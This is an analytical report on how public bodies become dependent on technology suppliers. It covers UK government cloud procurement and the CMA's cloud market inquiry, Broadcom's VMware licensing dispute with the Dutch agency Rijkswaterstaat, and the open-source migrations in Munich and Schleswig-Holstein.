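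Both policies addressed lock-in. The Cloud First guidance says the government wants a range of suppliers, to spread risk and limit market dominance, and that "organisations should be aware of and actively manage vendor lock-in". A companion guide has a section on the subject. This counts against the claim that treating a decision as a cloud migration hides the loss of bargaining power, since British officials were told to consider lock-in. But each organisation applied the guidance to its own contracts, and the Cabinet Office told the CMA that departments could choose their suppliers freely, so the state's combined reliance could still grow.

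The Crown Commercial Service, the central purchasing agency, later tried to restore competition. In November 2023 it launched a second purchasing route, Cloud Compute 2, which requires buyers to run a competition. The agency lobbied four or five large departments to use the new route, but government digital officials told the CMA that departments generally still preferred G-Cloud.

Other help for departments probably made them less likely to switch providers. *Government's Cloud First policy is 12* (2025), a government blog post, lists free or cheap courses from AWS, Microsoft and Oracle among the support for staff. The courses address a shortage of skills, but expertise in one company's cloud is less useful on another's.

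### The failure of UKCloud

UKCloud is the clearest British case of an alternative to the American cloud companies disappearing. It started in 2011 as Skyscape, sold mainly to the public sector and was for some years one of the largest suppliers on G-Cloud. According to Computer Weekly, it had a discount agreement with the Crown Commercial Service, as did Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It went into compulsory liquidation in October 2022. By the time of the CMA's inquiry, the six companies with discount agreements were all American: AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

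The outcome fits the prediction, but the cause is less clear. Former UKCloud employees told the CMA that officials commonly waived, changed or ignored rules to accommodate hyperscalers. Microsoft and AWS also opened British data centres in 2016, which removed much of the advantage of being a domestic supplier. The CMA found that large cloud companies have lower average costs and that customers want a wide range of services, so UKCloud might have struggled even if every purchase had been fair. A company can also fail because of its own debts and decisions, and one liquidation is not enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

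Whatever the cause, departments had one fewer company to choose from at their next renewal. UKCloud's customers had to find new suppliers quickly, which shows that relying on a small domestic company can also expose a ministry to interruption.

### The Cabinet Office paper of 2024

In April 2024 the technology news site The Register disclosed a paper by Nesbitt-Smith that was circulating in Whitehall. According to Data Center Dynamics, the paper warned that the government's approach to cloud risked "concentration and vendor lock-in that inhibit UK government's negotiating power". It said that unless the approach changed, the public sector could within a decade lose its ability to negotiate favourable terms.

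This is the most direct official statement of the problem, but it is weaker evidence than its wording suggests. Nesbitt-Smith was proposing a central marketplace of ready-made cloud environments for departments, so the warning was also an argument for that project. Neither Data Center Dynamics nor IT Brew's *Cloud lock-in could entrench AWS and Azure across UK government, report warns* reports any calculation behind the ten-year horizon. As one measure of the trend, IT Brew reports that the value of AWS's government contracts rose by 76 per cent in the financial year 2022/23.

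The government replied with its count of suppliers and said it kept Cloud First under regular review. The count did not show how spending was divided, since two companies can receive most of the money even when thousands are on the list. AWS said that departments were saving up to 60 per cent and that it had to keep earning their business. A supplier has to do that if its customers can leave, but how easily British departments could leave was in dispute.

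### Discounts without a threat to leave

The government has tried to use its size mainly through discount agreements called memoranda of understanding. The Crown Commercial Service negotiates one with each company from a standard template. Each memorandum sets minimum terms for every public body, including discounts that a small department could not obtain alone, and any body may negotiate better terms. The Crown Commercial Service's *Cross departmental memorandums of understanding* (2020) explains that both sides benefit when public bodies use the standard terms by default. One public customer told the CMA that the newer memoranda were generally better than the older ones.

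But these discounts gave the government little bargaining power. The Crown Commercial Service could not threaten to take the government's business elsewhere, because departments chose their own suppliers. The National Audit Office found that officials also lacked data on future demand, so the Service could not promise a company more business in return for better terms. Every large company had an agreement, so none had much reason to fear exclusion.

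Discounts can deepen reliance. An unnamed expert quoted by IT Brew said that AWS offered larger discounts in return for advance payment and minimum yearly spending, and that a later government would find these commitments extremely hard to end. The claim rests on this one source, but the incentive is plausible, because a department that has committed to a minimum spend with AWS gains little from moving work to a rival before it reaches that minimum.

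Acting as one customer would strengthen the British public sector's bargaining position, but would not make it the equal of AWS. The public sector spends about £1 billion a year on cloud services, roughly a tenth of the British market, and the CMA found that individual public bodies were among the largest customers of most of the suppliers it contacted. If Nesbitt-Smith's split is right, around £450 million of the £1 billion goes to AWS. That is about half a per cent of the company's worldwide sales, which passed $100 billion in 2024. Losing the British government as a customer would embarrass AWS and damage its British business, but would not threaten the company.

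In its *Cloud Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which invites proposals from industry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes the public sector as one of the world's largest cloud customers but admits that "we do not consistently act like one". DSIT blames fragmented demand and purchases that suit individual organisations, and asks for ways to forecast demand nationally. The government had begun to collect better spending data only the year before, according to its blog post *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025).

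### What the competition inquiry found

Ofcom, the communications regulator, referred the cloud market to the CMA in October 2023 over the objections of Amazon and Microsoft, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*. The inquiry covered both private and public customers. The CMA collected information from suppliers and customers, calculated market shares and profits, and compared the prices Microsoft charged rival clouds with those it charged its own customers. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) concluded that competition was not working well.

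| Subject | Finding | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic computing and storage, 2024 | Microsoft and AWS 30–40% each, Google 5–10% | Measured for the UK and the European Economic Area together |
| Tools for building and running applications, 2024 | Microsoft 20–30%, AWS 10–20%, Google 5–10% | Measured for the same area |
| Profits | Microsoft and AWS earned well above their cost of capital for several years | Measured |
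| Switching | Under 1% of customers change supplier each year | Measured |
| Microsoft's licences | Rival clouds can pay more than some of Microsoft's own customers | Measured price comparison |
| Overpayment | About £500m a year across all UK customers | Illustration that assumes prices 5% too high |

Low switching alone does not prove lock-in, because satisfied customers also stay, so the CMA also cites evidence of obstacles to switching. Cloud companies charged *egress fees* for moving data out, which most affected smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. Their services also differ in features and interfaces, so a customer has to rebuild software and retrain staff to move. Many customers thought that the costs of switching or of using several clouds outweighed the benefits. That judgement is reasonable for each customer, but it leaves suppliers with little need to compete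 for customers who have already chosen a rival.

Microsoft's licensing terms can turn reliance on one of its products into reliance on another. A department that uses Windows Server, a common operating system for servers, can run it on AWS or Google instead of Microsoft's own cloud, Azure. But AWS and Google have to buy the software from Microsoft, sometimes at a higher price than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers, and they pass on at least part of the cost. In most cases the department cannot transfer its existing licences to AWS or Google. A choice of operating system made years earlier can therefore push the department towards Azure.

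People have read more into the £500 million figure than its basis supports. The CMA took the £10.5 billion that British customers spent in 2024 and calculated how much they would have overpaid if prices were 5 per cent above the competitive level. It did not find that prices were 5 per cent too high, and it reported that some cloud prices had risen while others had fallen. On the same assumption, the public sector's £1 billion a year would include nearly £50 million of overpayment. Nobody has published a measured figure for what British public bodies overpay.

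The CMA also cleared some practices. It found that rivals could profitably compete against agreements that commit customers to a minimum spend, and that free introductory credits were not currently harming competition. The first finding offers ministries limited reassurance, because the CMA noted that such agreements work differently in the public sector. In July 2025 it also judged that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud providers, although it expected AI to matter more to customers over time.

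### Why the CMA accepted voluntary commitments

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's Board prioritise investigating whether Microsoft and AWS have *strategic market status* in cloud services. This legal designation applies to companies with entrenched power in a digital market and lets the CMA impose binding rules on their conduct. The group believed nothing else could deal with all the harms it had found.

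The CMA's Board decided otherwise in March 2026. *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) announced voluntary changes by Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services, along with a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software. The Board's chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, took no part in the decision.

The Board chose this course mainly because it thought that investigating business software while continuing talks on cloud would bring the greatest benefit soonest. The government had also told the CMA to use its powers proportionately and to promote growth, and customers wanted remedies that would preserve the new products they valued. The Board kept the option of returning to formal powers.

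Microsoft and AWS agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch, including those moving only one service, and to allow at least 180 days for the move. Microsoft had allowed 60 days and AWS 90. Both also agreed to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds used side by side, and to connect their data centres directly.

These changes lower one part of the cost of switching. Customers who switch must still rebuild software and retrain staff, and the CMA said the effect on customers' choices "remains to be seen". It saw no material progress on licensing, which helps explain why it chose a formal investigation there.

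Opinions on the decision split partly along commercial lines. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called it "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Simon Hansford, a former chief executive of UKCloud and now an executive at the British cloud company Civo, replied that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. The law firm Macfarlanes points out in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* that the CMA's board departed from the recommendation of its own independent group.

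Hansford's objection applies to some commitments more than others. Both companies agreed to write the new egress terms into British customers' contracts, so a department could rely on them even if the CMA did nothing. The promises to make their clouds work together better are less specific, and a customer would find it hard to show that a company had broken them.

The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records an October update, which found that the companies could take further action, and a November call for evidence on two technical obstacles to using several clouds. Also in October, the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft in business software. *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling. Designation would let the CMA set binding rules on the licences, but it would not settle what any such rules should be.

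None of this deals with orders from a supplier's home government. The CMA says that decisions about technological sovereignty are "clearly for government to make", since they involve security and industrial policy as well as competition. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised the government's handling of the issue in *Rewiring the state* (June 2026), which called the government "worryingly comfortable" with dependence on a few large suppliers and described reliance on overseas technology as a weakness that adversaries could exploit.

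### How many public bodies depend on hyperscalers

Figures published in July 2026 suggest that British public bodies depend almost completely on American cloud companies. The Next Web's *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of central and local public bodies spent money on hyperscale cloud in 2023/24. Including software that runs on those clouds raises the share to 99 per cent of more than 1,100 organisations. The article credits the analysis to Computer Weekly but does not define these categories.

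The percentages count every body that spent anything, so a council with one small website on AWS counts as much as a department that runs its main systems there. The figures show how widely public bodies use hyperscalers, but not how many would struggle to leave them.

The Next Web reports that £9.9 billion, or 55 per cent of the £17.7 billion that public bodies spent with major technology suppliers, went to hyperscalers or their resellers. That is almost ten times the government's estimate of its cloud spending. The most likely explanation is that the total includes office software, other licences and perhaps equipment, since resellers handle many companies' products. The figure may be a fair guide to how much business passes through these companies, but it is not a reliable measure of cloud spending.

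### What the policy has delivered

The move to the cloud had advantages. The government credits Cloud First with better services, lower costs and improved security. Customers told the CMA that cloud companies offered them quality, innovation and advantages over running their own machines. DSIT says that 60 per cent of government digital services have migrated to the cloud, while 28 per cent of the public sector's technology is still outdated.

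These benefits are no better measured than the overpayment. AWS's "up to 60 percent" is a seller's best case, and the government gives no total for the benefits it claims. These claims also mostly compare the cloud with ageing servers. It is harder to tell whether public bodies could have had much the same benefits while dividing their spending among more suppliers. Doing so would have required more engineering and perhaps meant smaller discounts, but departments would also have had staff who knew how to use another cloud.

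IT Pro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report* reports that both companies rejected the CMA's findings. Microsoft argued that investment and AI had made the market more competitive than ever, and complained that the recommendations left out Google, which was growing quickly. The CMA's figures partly support this, since Google's share had risen since 2020, but it was still far below those of AWS and Microsoft. The argument about AI may have become stronger since July 2025. If departments now choose a cloud for its AI models, a newcomer with better models could win customers from AWS or Microsoft. But AI models could also give customers another reason to stay with the cloud they already use.

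### The forecast and the next contract

The prediction that Britain will lose its ability to negotiate covers the period to about 2034, so it is too early to judge it, but a Home Office contract offers an early test. Kelly (2026), in *AWS cloud contract could cost Home Office over £1 billion*, describes a notice for a planned AWS renewal worth £1.06 billion including VAT, compared with about £450 million for the contract signed in 2023. The new contract would run for two years from December 2027, with a possible two-year extension.

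The Home Office may be paying more because it is buying more computing, so the higher total does not establish what Kelly calls a significant price hike. The 2023 contract lasted about three years and cost roughly £150 million a year. The new one would cost about £264 million a year over four years, or £220 million without VAT, and it adds cloud backups. British cloud spending has grown by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020, and at that rate a £150 million annual bill would reach about £430 million in four years. Showing a price rise would require comparing what the Home Office pays for the same service under each contract.

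On 2 December 2026 the government announced a National Cloud Infrastructure Programme to centralise the £1 billion a year that departments now mostly spend separately. According to *Government launches new cloud buying program* (Woollacott, 2026), the programme aims to reduce reliance on individual suppliers and give British companies more opportunities. This is the closest Britain has come to giving someone the job of bargaining for the whole public sector.

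The first stage should be in place in late 2027, just as the new Home Office contract is due to begin. If the department signs on the planned terms, between a fifth and a quarter of the spending the programme is meant to pool could be committed to AWS until 2029, and possibly until 2031.

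## Broadcom's new licence terms and the Dutch infrastructure agency

Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the Netherlands' main roads and waterways, faced a clear price rise for software it already used, whereas the Home Office's larger AWS bill may not reflect higher prices. The agency had bought permanent licences from the American company VMware for about fifteen years. In November 2023 Broadcom, an American maker of chips and software, took over VMware. Broadcom stopped selling permanent licences and moved customers to subscriptions, which would have cost the agency almost twice what it had been paying. Rijkswaterstaat decided to leave VMware, but it needed two to three years to do so and went to court to keep its software supported in the meantime.

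### Why virtualisation software is hard to replace

VMware makes virtualisation software, which divides a physical server's processor, memory and storage among several *virtual machines*. Each behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, so an organisation can run many applications on a few servers and move them when a server fails. Rijkswaterstaat used VMware for systems that manage tunnels, locks and bridges. According to GIXtools' *Dutch court forces Broadcom to support VMware migration*, a repost of a Network World article, the agency had bought the basic product, vSphere, and VMware's tools for networks, storage, central management and recovery after a failure.

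An organisation's applications run on its virtualisation software, so replacing it affects all of them. Staff have to convert and test each virtual machine, rebuild the network and recovery arrangements, and learn new tools while the tunnels stay open. Accenture's *Op Weg naar Weerbare Virtualisatie* (2026), a report for a task force of the Dutch interior ministry, says that choosing and introducing a new platform takes one to several years. It assesses ten alternatives, including products from Microsoft, Nutanix and Proxmox.

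Accenture advises organisations on projects like these, so it has some interest in them looking difficult. But the European Commission also considers VMware technically complex to replace and calls switching disruptive and time-consuming, as quoted in *Broadcom vernietigt Europese cloudmarkt met VMware-praktijken* (Monterie, 2026).

### From permanent licences to subscriptions

Under the old licences, a customer paid once for the right to use the software indefinitely and could buy support separately, which covered updates, security fixes and technical help. According to Accenture, Broadcom replaced these licences with subscriptions from 1 January 2024. The right to use the software now ends when the customer stops paying. Broadcom also sells more of the products in bundles, and Accenture tells Dutch public bodies to expect price rises of 10 per cent a year.

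The change weakened customers' outside option. A customer with a permanent licence who disliked the price of support could let the support lapse for a while and keep using the software, though the security risk grew with every missed update. Subscribers must renew to keep operating, so, as Accenture points out, they can no longer pause renewal to put pressure on the supplier, or move to another platform in stages after their payments stop. A ministry that rents a hosted AI model is in much the same position.

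### A year of short extensions

Rijkswaterstaat's three-year support agreement was due to end in July 2024. That June, Broadcom declined to extend it and offered a new deal costing €18.65 million over three years, according to GIXtools' *A timeline of Broadcom/VMware and Siemens licensing dispute* (2025). The agency replied that it would risk running its licensed software without support while it explored other options. It also asked resellers for support, but in August they quoted only for subscriptions, at 85 per cent more than it had been paying. Techzine's *Court orders VMware to provide support to Dutch ministry* puts the yearly cost at €2.1 million before and €4 million after.

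Broadcom extended support in short steps. In July it offered to continue support until the end of September if the agency signed a new agreement by the 13th of that month. When the agency objected, Broadcom moved the end date to 1 November. In October it offered a last, limited extension to 23 July 2025. Rijkswaterstaat asked for three years instead, and Broadcom repeated its subscription offer at a higher price. None of these extensions gave the agency enough time to leave, so it faced each new deadline without a replacement ready.

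In March 2025 Rijkswaterstaat told Broadcom that it would phase out VMware over two to three years. It offered €2.2 million a year for support during the move, on the grounds that it no longer needed Broadcom to develop the products. Broadcom refused within a week. It also declined to hand over the source code, which would have let the agency arrange its own maintenance.

The agency went to court. An escrow clause like the one Ramos and Stojmenova Duh recommend might have given it the code, but only if the clause applied when a supplier refused support as well as when it collapsed. The agency would then have needed engineers who could maintain another company's virtualisation software.

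### The figures against the condition for staying

The price at which a customer would save money by leaving a supplier depends partly on the cost of switching. Rijkswaterstaat's switching cost is not public, but the agency's other figures show how high it could have been before staying became cheaper. The table is based on the assumption that a rival product would be equally useful and cost €2.1 million a year, the same as the agency's old bill.

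| Offer | Price per year | Highest switching cost at which leaving pays, over five years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers' quotes, August 2024 | €4.0m | €9.5m | €19m |
| Broadcom's offer, June 2024 | €6.2m | about €21m | about €41m |

If the €4 million price rose by 10 per cent a year, the agency would pay about €24.4 million over five years rather than €20 million, and leaving would save money even if the move cost nearly €14 million. A buyer that compares only first-year prices will therefore stay with its supplier too long.

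Rijkswaterstaat's decision to leave suggests that it expected the move to cost less than these limits or did not trust Broadcom's future prices. Techzine also reports that the increase did not fit the agency's budget, a reason that does not depend on a ten-year calculation.

These limits hold only if support continues during the move. Broadcom's last extension ended in July 2025, but the agency expected to finish moving between March 2027 and March 2028. For at least nineteen months, it would have had to either buy the subscription it was trying to avoid or run tunnels and locks on unsupported software. At €4 million a year, two years of the subscription would have cost €8 million. This is a severe form of hold-up, because even a customer that has decided to leave must pay the higher price until it has left.

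### What the court ordered

On 27 June 2025 the preliminary relief judge of the District Court of The Hague ruled for the agency. Judges in this procedure give provisional orders in urgent cases and do not finally settle the dispute. Broadcom had to supply updates, security fixes and technical help for the agency's permanent licences for up to two years, at €1.8 million a year. If it failed to comply, it would have to pay €250,000 a day, up to €25 million.

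Two years at that price cost €3.6 million, so the order made the transition €4.4 million cheaper than two years of the subscription. The price was even lower than the €2.2 million a year that Rijkswaterstaat had offered.

The judge held that Broadcom's refusal to help with the exit was "contrary to the duty of care that society expects" of it (Techzine's translation). The agency had invested millions in the products over many years and used them to manage vital infrastructure. This reasoning limited how far a supplier could exploit a customer's reliance, but left Broadcom free to charge what it liked for new subscriptions.

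Dutch courts had gone in this direction before. In 2022, the District Court of Oost-Brabant ordered an IT supplier to help a customer move to a competitor, although the two had not agreed on exit terms (Vonk and Leemeijer, 2023, *Vordering in kort geding tot meewerken aan migratie naar nieuwe IT-dienstverlener*). But the law was unsettled. Lawyers increasingly wrote of a "special" duty of care for IT suppliers, and *De “bijzondere” zorgplicht van de IT-dienstverlener* (Hangelbroek and Leemeijer, 2024) objected that nobody had made clear how it differed from the ordinary one. A municipality that uses VMware for its office systems could not be sure of the same result as an agency that uses it for tunnels.

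The maximum penalty could look small to Broadcom, at about a third of one per cent of the $8.5 billion it aimed to earn from VMware each year. But it is more than the €18.65 million that Broadcom had asked Rijkswaterstaat to pay over three years, so defying the order would have cost more than the contract was worth. A company might still accept that loss to discourage other customers from suing.

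It is unclear whether Broadcom appealed or how much of the move Rijkswaterstaat has completed. The court-ordered support ends around mid-2027. If the agency needs the full three years it mentioned in March 2025, it will have to negotiate again for support in the last months.

Getting the updates may also have been harder than the order implied. Techzine's *Broadcom customers with perpetual VMware license face patching issues* reports that some holders of permanent licences could not download security fixes, and that support staff told them delays might last up to 90 days. Broadcom said it was preparing a separate process for these customers. Techzine thought Rijkswaterstaat might be among those affected but did not confirm this.

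### Broadcom's case for its prices

Broadcom presents subscriptions as the normal way to sell business software and says its bundles give customers more for their money. When it stopped selling permanent licences in December 2023, it announced it was halving the list price of its full bundle, VMware Cloud Foundation. A customer that uses most of the bundle could well benefit. Rijkswaterstaat already used several of the products in it, so the common complaint that Broadcom makes customers pay for tools they do not want applies less to the agency than to many others.

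The 85 per cent figure appears to compare a yearly bill for support alone with a subscription that covers both support and licences, because the agency had paid for its licences separately. Measured over the whole life of the software, the increase would be smaller. But Rijkswaterstaat could not recover what it had spent on the licences, and under the subscription it would have paid again for a right it already held.

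The press has reported larger increases. GIXtools mentions customers who reported rises of up to 500 per cent, and Monterie cites a claim by CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers, that renewals at ten or more times the old price are still widespread. CISPE has a stake in the dispute, since it has filed a complaint about Broadcom with the European Commission and many of its members resell services built on VMware. Its figures may still be accurate for small providers, whose terms differ from those of a government agency.

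Broadcom made some concessions. Techzine's *perpetual licentie* reports that Broadcom extended support for holders of permanent licences after criticism. The company also gave Rijkswaterstaat repeated extensions, and it had no obvious duty to keep developing an old product at the old price. Its refusal to sell support to a customer that was leaving anyway is the hardest part of its conduct to defend. Supporting old licences costs money, but Broadcom had already offered to do it until July 2025, and its main commercial reason to stop was that the agency might then sign the subscription.

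### A change of owner that no tender had assessed

Rijkswaterstaat had agreed its support terms with VMware years before Broadcom wrote the new ones, so it could not have taken Broadcom's prices into account, however carefully it compared bidders. Fifteen years of investment had already locked the agency in by making VMware expensive to leave, and the takeover brought in an owner more willing to use that lock-in.

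Competition authorities examined the takeover with other concerns in mind. *Navigating foreclosure theories across different jurisdictions* (2025), by the economics consultancy CRA, explains that the British review focused on whether the merged company would refuse to certify its rivals' hardware for use with VMware. That is a sensible concern when the merging companies do not compete directly. But existing customers were as dependent on VMware before the sale as after it, so a test of what the merger changes in the market can easily miss a new owner's plans for prices.

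Advance warning would have helped only a little. If Rijkswaterstaat had started to leave when Broadcom announced the deal in May 2022, a move of two to three years would have ended between May 2024 and May 2025, close to or after the end of its support agreement. Few public bodies would begin such a project because of a rumour about prices.

Accenture therefore advises public bodies to include exit plans and takeover clauses in their contracts as standard. It says that buyers have usually chosen software on technology, ease of use, support and total cost. It doubts that their risk analyses have assessed dependence on suppliers well, because those analyses have seldom changed a decision. This supports the claim that public buyers overlook bargaining power, though Accenture is describing general practice, not Rijkswaterstaat's own purchasing.

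The Dutch state can intervene directly when the company for sale is Dutch. In November 2025 the American firm Kyndryl announced that it would buy Solvinity, which runs the platform for DigiD, the login that citizens use for public services. The deal needed approval from the Dutch investment screening authority, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Dutch court rejects request to suspend prohibition on public interest concerns*. The government prohibited it, and a court refused to suspend the ban. Solvinity's majority shareholder has since started another legal challenge, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch government faces new legal challenge over blocked US takeover* (2026). Such screening offers little protection when one American company buys another, and most suppliers of frontier AI models are American.

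### Where a domestic court's power ends

American customers have also gone to court over VMware. AT&T claimed that its contract entitled it to two more years of support. A judge temporarily ordered Broadcom to continue the service, according to Slaughter and May's *Navigating digital transformation*, and the two companies settled in November 2024. In July 2026, T-Mobile US was fighting for extended support while it moved away from VMware, according to Techzine's *T-Mobile USA wil af van VMware en strijdt om support* (2026). Customers gain some bargaining power from litigation if they can afford the lawyers and keep their systems running until a judge decides.

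The Dutch court could help because Broadcom was able to support the agency and no law stopped it. The two sides disagreed about price and terms, and the penalty made refusal more expensive. But under an American sanctions order like the one that affected the International Criminal Court, Broadcom would have to break American law to obey the Dutch judge, and it has far more to lose in the United States than €25 million. The judge could fine the company but not lift the order, and would probably find it harder to call a supplier careless for obeying its own country's law.

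Accenture lists an American executive order among the events that could leave Dutch public bodies without their systems, and warns that a supplier's home government could also block software updates. Rijkswaterstaat's permanent licences would give it some protection in that case, because software already installed on its own servers could keep running while it looked for a replacement.

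## Leaving Microsoft in Munich and Schleswig-Holstein

Rijkswaterstaat's move away from VMware is too recent to show whether a public body that leaves a supplier stays away. Two German public bodies have longer records. In 2003 the city of Munich voted to replace Windows and Microsoft Office on its desktop computers. It had switched about 15,000 computers by 2013, but in 2017 it voted to return to Microsoft. The state of Schleswig-Holstein has replaced most of its Microsoft office software and all of its Microsoft email. In August 2026 it started replacing Windows in the head of government's office. Both chose *open-source* software, whose code anyone may inspect, change and run without paying a licence fee.

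### Why Munich voted for Linux

Microsoft was about to stop supporting Windows NT 4.0, which ran on most of Munich's more than 10,000 municipal desktops. Feilner (2013) explains in *LiMux* that the city therefore had to move to a new system. Even if it had stayed with Microsoft, staff would have had to learn a new system and technicians would have had to retest the city's applications. The relevant switching cost was therefore only the extra cost of choosing Linux, a free operating system, over a newer version of Windows.

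Munich left Microsoft mainly to gain strategic independence from software suppliers, not to save money, according to Interoperable Europe's *The LiMux Project in Munich* (2008). Linux Voice's *How Munich switched 15,000 PCs from Windows to Linux* reports that the Social Democrats (SPD) also wanted the city to pay local firms rather than a large American company. One councillor, Boris Schwartz, told eWeek that the vote broke Microsoft's "monopolylike position". IT decisions can therefore address bargaining power openly if elected politicians raise it.

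### What the threat to leave was worth

A buyer that can show it is able and willing to leave gets better terms even if it never leaves, because the supplier has to make staying worthwhile.

Microsoft took Munich's threat seriously. A senior sales executive had told managers "under NO circumstances" to lose to Linux, TechRepublic reports. Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, interrupted a skiing holiday in March 2003 to make a revised offer, and two months later the company cut the price by millions of euros more. American press reports that summer put the total cut at 35 per cent, from $36.6 million to $23.7 million. The Linux bid, from IBM and the German company SuSE, was $35.7 million.

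If those figures are right, Munich gave up a discount of almost $13 million and chose an option that looked $12 million more expensive. A city that only wanted a cheaper deal could have stayed with Microsoft. *How Munich switched 15,000 PCs from Windows to Linux* reports that the mayor, who was short of English words, kept asking Ballmer "What else can you offer?" and that Ballmer was impressed by his hard bargaining. The detailed rival bid probably did more to win the discount than the mayor's technique. Britain's Crown Commercial Service had no comparable threat behind its discount agreements.

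One negotiation is weak evidence, and Microsoft's opening price may have left room for a cut. Microsoft also feared that other organisations would follow Munich, so the discount reflected more than the value of Munich's own business. If many cities made the same threat, later ones might get much less. Information Age's *Defection in Munich* did expect other customers to study the terms Ballmer had offered and reconsider their own position.

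### Ten years of migration and a disputed saving

Munich's council gave final approval for the move to Linux in June 2004. According to WordDisk, a copy of Wikipedia, the city paused that summer to study software patents and only began moving computers in late 2006. By May 2009, 12,000 of them had OpenOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, but just 1,800 ran Linux. By October 2013, more than 15,000 of about 18,000 desktops had both.

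According to Ubuntu, which supplied Munich's version of Linux, the project had cost €23 million by August 2013, compared with an estimated €34 million for upgrading to Windows 7 and newer versions of Office. The comparison includes outside contractors and the hours city staff spent on management, training and testing. A study that Microsoft commissioned from Hewlett-Packard put the cost at about €60 million for Linux and €17 million for Microsoft, but it was based on the older Windows XP and Office 2003, while the city's estimate was based on Windows 7. Both estimates came from parties with an interest in the result, and nobody could observe what the other choice would have cost.

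### Why Munich went back

In 2017 a Munich coalition of the SPD, which had backed Linux in 2003, and the conservative CSU voted to return to Windows by 2020. *Open source migration*, from heise online, gives staff dissatisfaction as one reason. *Open source FTW*, a press report from 2024, gives cost as another. Other accounts cite a lack of training.

Consultants hired by the city, including Accenture, had traced most of the trouble to the way Munich organised its IT rather than to Linux. The two causes are hard to separate, because an employee whose computer fails is unlikely to know whether the operating system or the support team is at fault. If the consultants were right, switching to Windows would not have been enough to fix the problem. About 3,000 desktops had also never moved to Linux, so the city had to support two systems, which probably made Linux look more expensive and less reliable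 than it would have been on its own.

A third explanation is political. The deputy mayor, Josef Schmid of the CSU, thought ideology had driven the original decision. Supporters of Linux pointed out that Microsoft had moved its German headquarters into the city in 2016, though the timing alone does not show that the move influenced the vote.

Press reports put the cost of returning at around €50 million, more than twice what the city said it had spent on leaving. A later coalition of the Greens and SPD moved back towards free software with a five-point programme.

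### Schleswig-Holstein's step-by-step replacement

Schleswig-Holstein started with broader support. In June 2018 its parliament voted unanimously to give open-source software a special role, according to *Digitalisierung in Schleswig-Holstein* (2018), a press release from the state's data protection commissioner. In 2021 the government announced plans to move 25,000 computers to LibreOffice, a successor to OpenOffice, by 2026. Neowin's *25000 German state computers will bid goodbye to Windows* reports that Linux was to replace Windows on the same machines by the end of 2026.

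A presentation by Schleswig-Holstein (2024) divides the work into six areas. The table below lists five, and the sixth is the directory that manages staff accounts.

| Area | Replacement | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Office software | LibreOffice for Microsoft Office | Standard since April 2024; almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration by late 2025 |
| Email and calendars | Open-Xchange and Thunderbird for Exchange and Outlook | April to October 2025 |
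| Shared files | Nextcloud for SharePoint | More than 12,000 users in late 2025 |
| Operating system | Linux for Windows | More than 200 staff in the state chancellery by September 2026 |
| Telephony | Open-source telephone system | Planned to run until 2029 |

The email switch covered more than 40,000 mailboxes and around 30,000 staff, from ministries to courts and police, according to heise online's *Schleswig-Holstein's e-mail systems converted to open source*.

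Replacing Windows is taking much longer. Schrödter (2026), the digital minister and head of the state chancellery, announced in mid-August that the chancellery had begun swapping its computers. It had largely finished by 19 September, according to s3nnet's *Lesezeichen · Nachfolger von Windows*. *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026) puts the whole programme at 60,000 computers, so the chancellery accounts for about one in 300. The state will almost certainly miss its original date for the rest.

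### Faults in courts, police and offices

To spare staff the work of sorting old appointments, the state copied all of them, more than nine million by mid-September 2025. Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange* (2025), Schrödter's letter to parliament, explains that the way the data was divided in the database could not handle that volume. Open-Xchange, which makes the software, and Dataport, the public IT body that runs it, had agreed on that division. Planning a meeting set off requests that slowed the system until, in the minister's words, the delays were no longer acceptable. Technicians rebuilt the database over four evenings, and the state postponed moves planned for that week, including some in the police, because it needed the staff for repairs.

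Schrödter wrote that staff could still send and receive email during this maintenance. But NRV SH, an association of judges, complained in *Gut gedacht, schlecht gemacht!* (2025) that repeated outages in the preceding weeks had cut judges off from their mail and endangered or delayed important decisions, such as those of investigating judges and judges on call. The association supported independence from American technology companies but thought the state had not tested the servers enough under load. Schrödter's own account of the database supports that criticism.

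A police union spoke of "chaos" in the interior ministry. Schrödter, who had earlier told staff that "you don't learn to ride a bike by watching", apologised to all of them. Wölbert's *Comment on the switch to open source* praises the programme but also lists a serious data protection mishap, overtime and poor involvement of the unions. DigitalHub.SH counts more than 2,000 incidents, about five for every hundred mailboxes. That ratio is a poor measure of the disruption because one overloaded database can hold up thousands of people.

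### What the state saves

The digital ministry expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and similar amounts in later years, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. It also expected one-off costs of €9 million that year for converting workplaces and developing the software. On those figures, the savings would cover the investment in about seven months.

The comparison leaves out what the state spent before 2026 and the time its employees lost. If a working day costs the state €300 per person and each of the 30,000 staff lost one day to the change, that would cost €9 million, as much as the one-off budget. A year's savings would cover less than two lost days per person. But most of this loss happens once, while the savings recur, so the programme could still produce a large net saving over ten years. It is also unclear how much of the 2026 saving comes from Windows,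 which heise online includes among the licences, since the chancellery only began replacing it that August.

Kianusch Stender, an SPD opposition politician, objected that far fewer than 80 per cent of employees could work properly with the new programs. In October 2026 ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reported on a study in which almost half of state employees rated the change positively. That is better than the complaints of 2025 might suggest, but still short of a majority.

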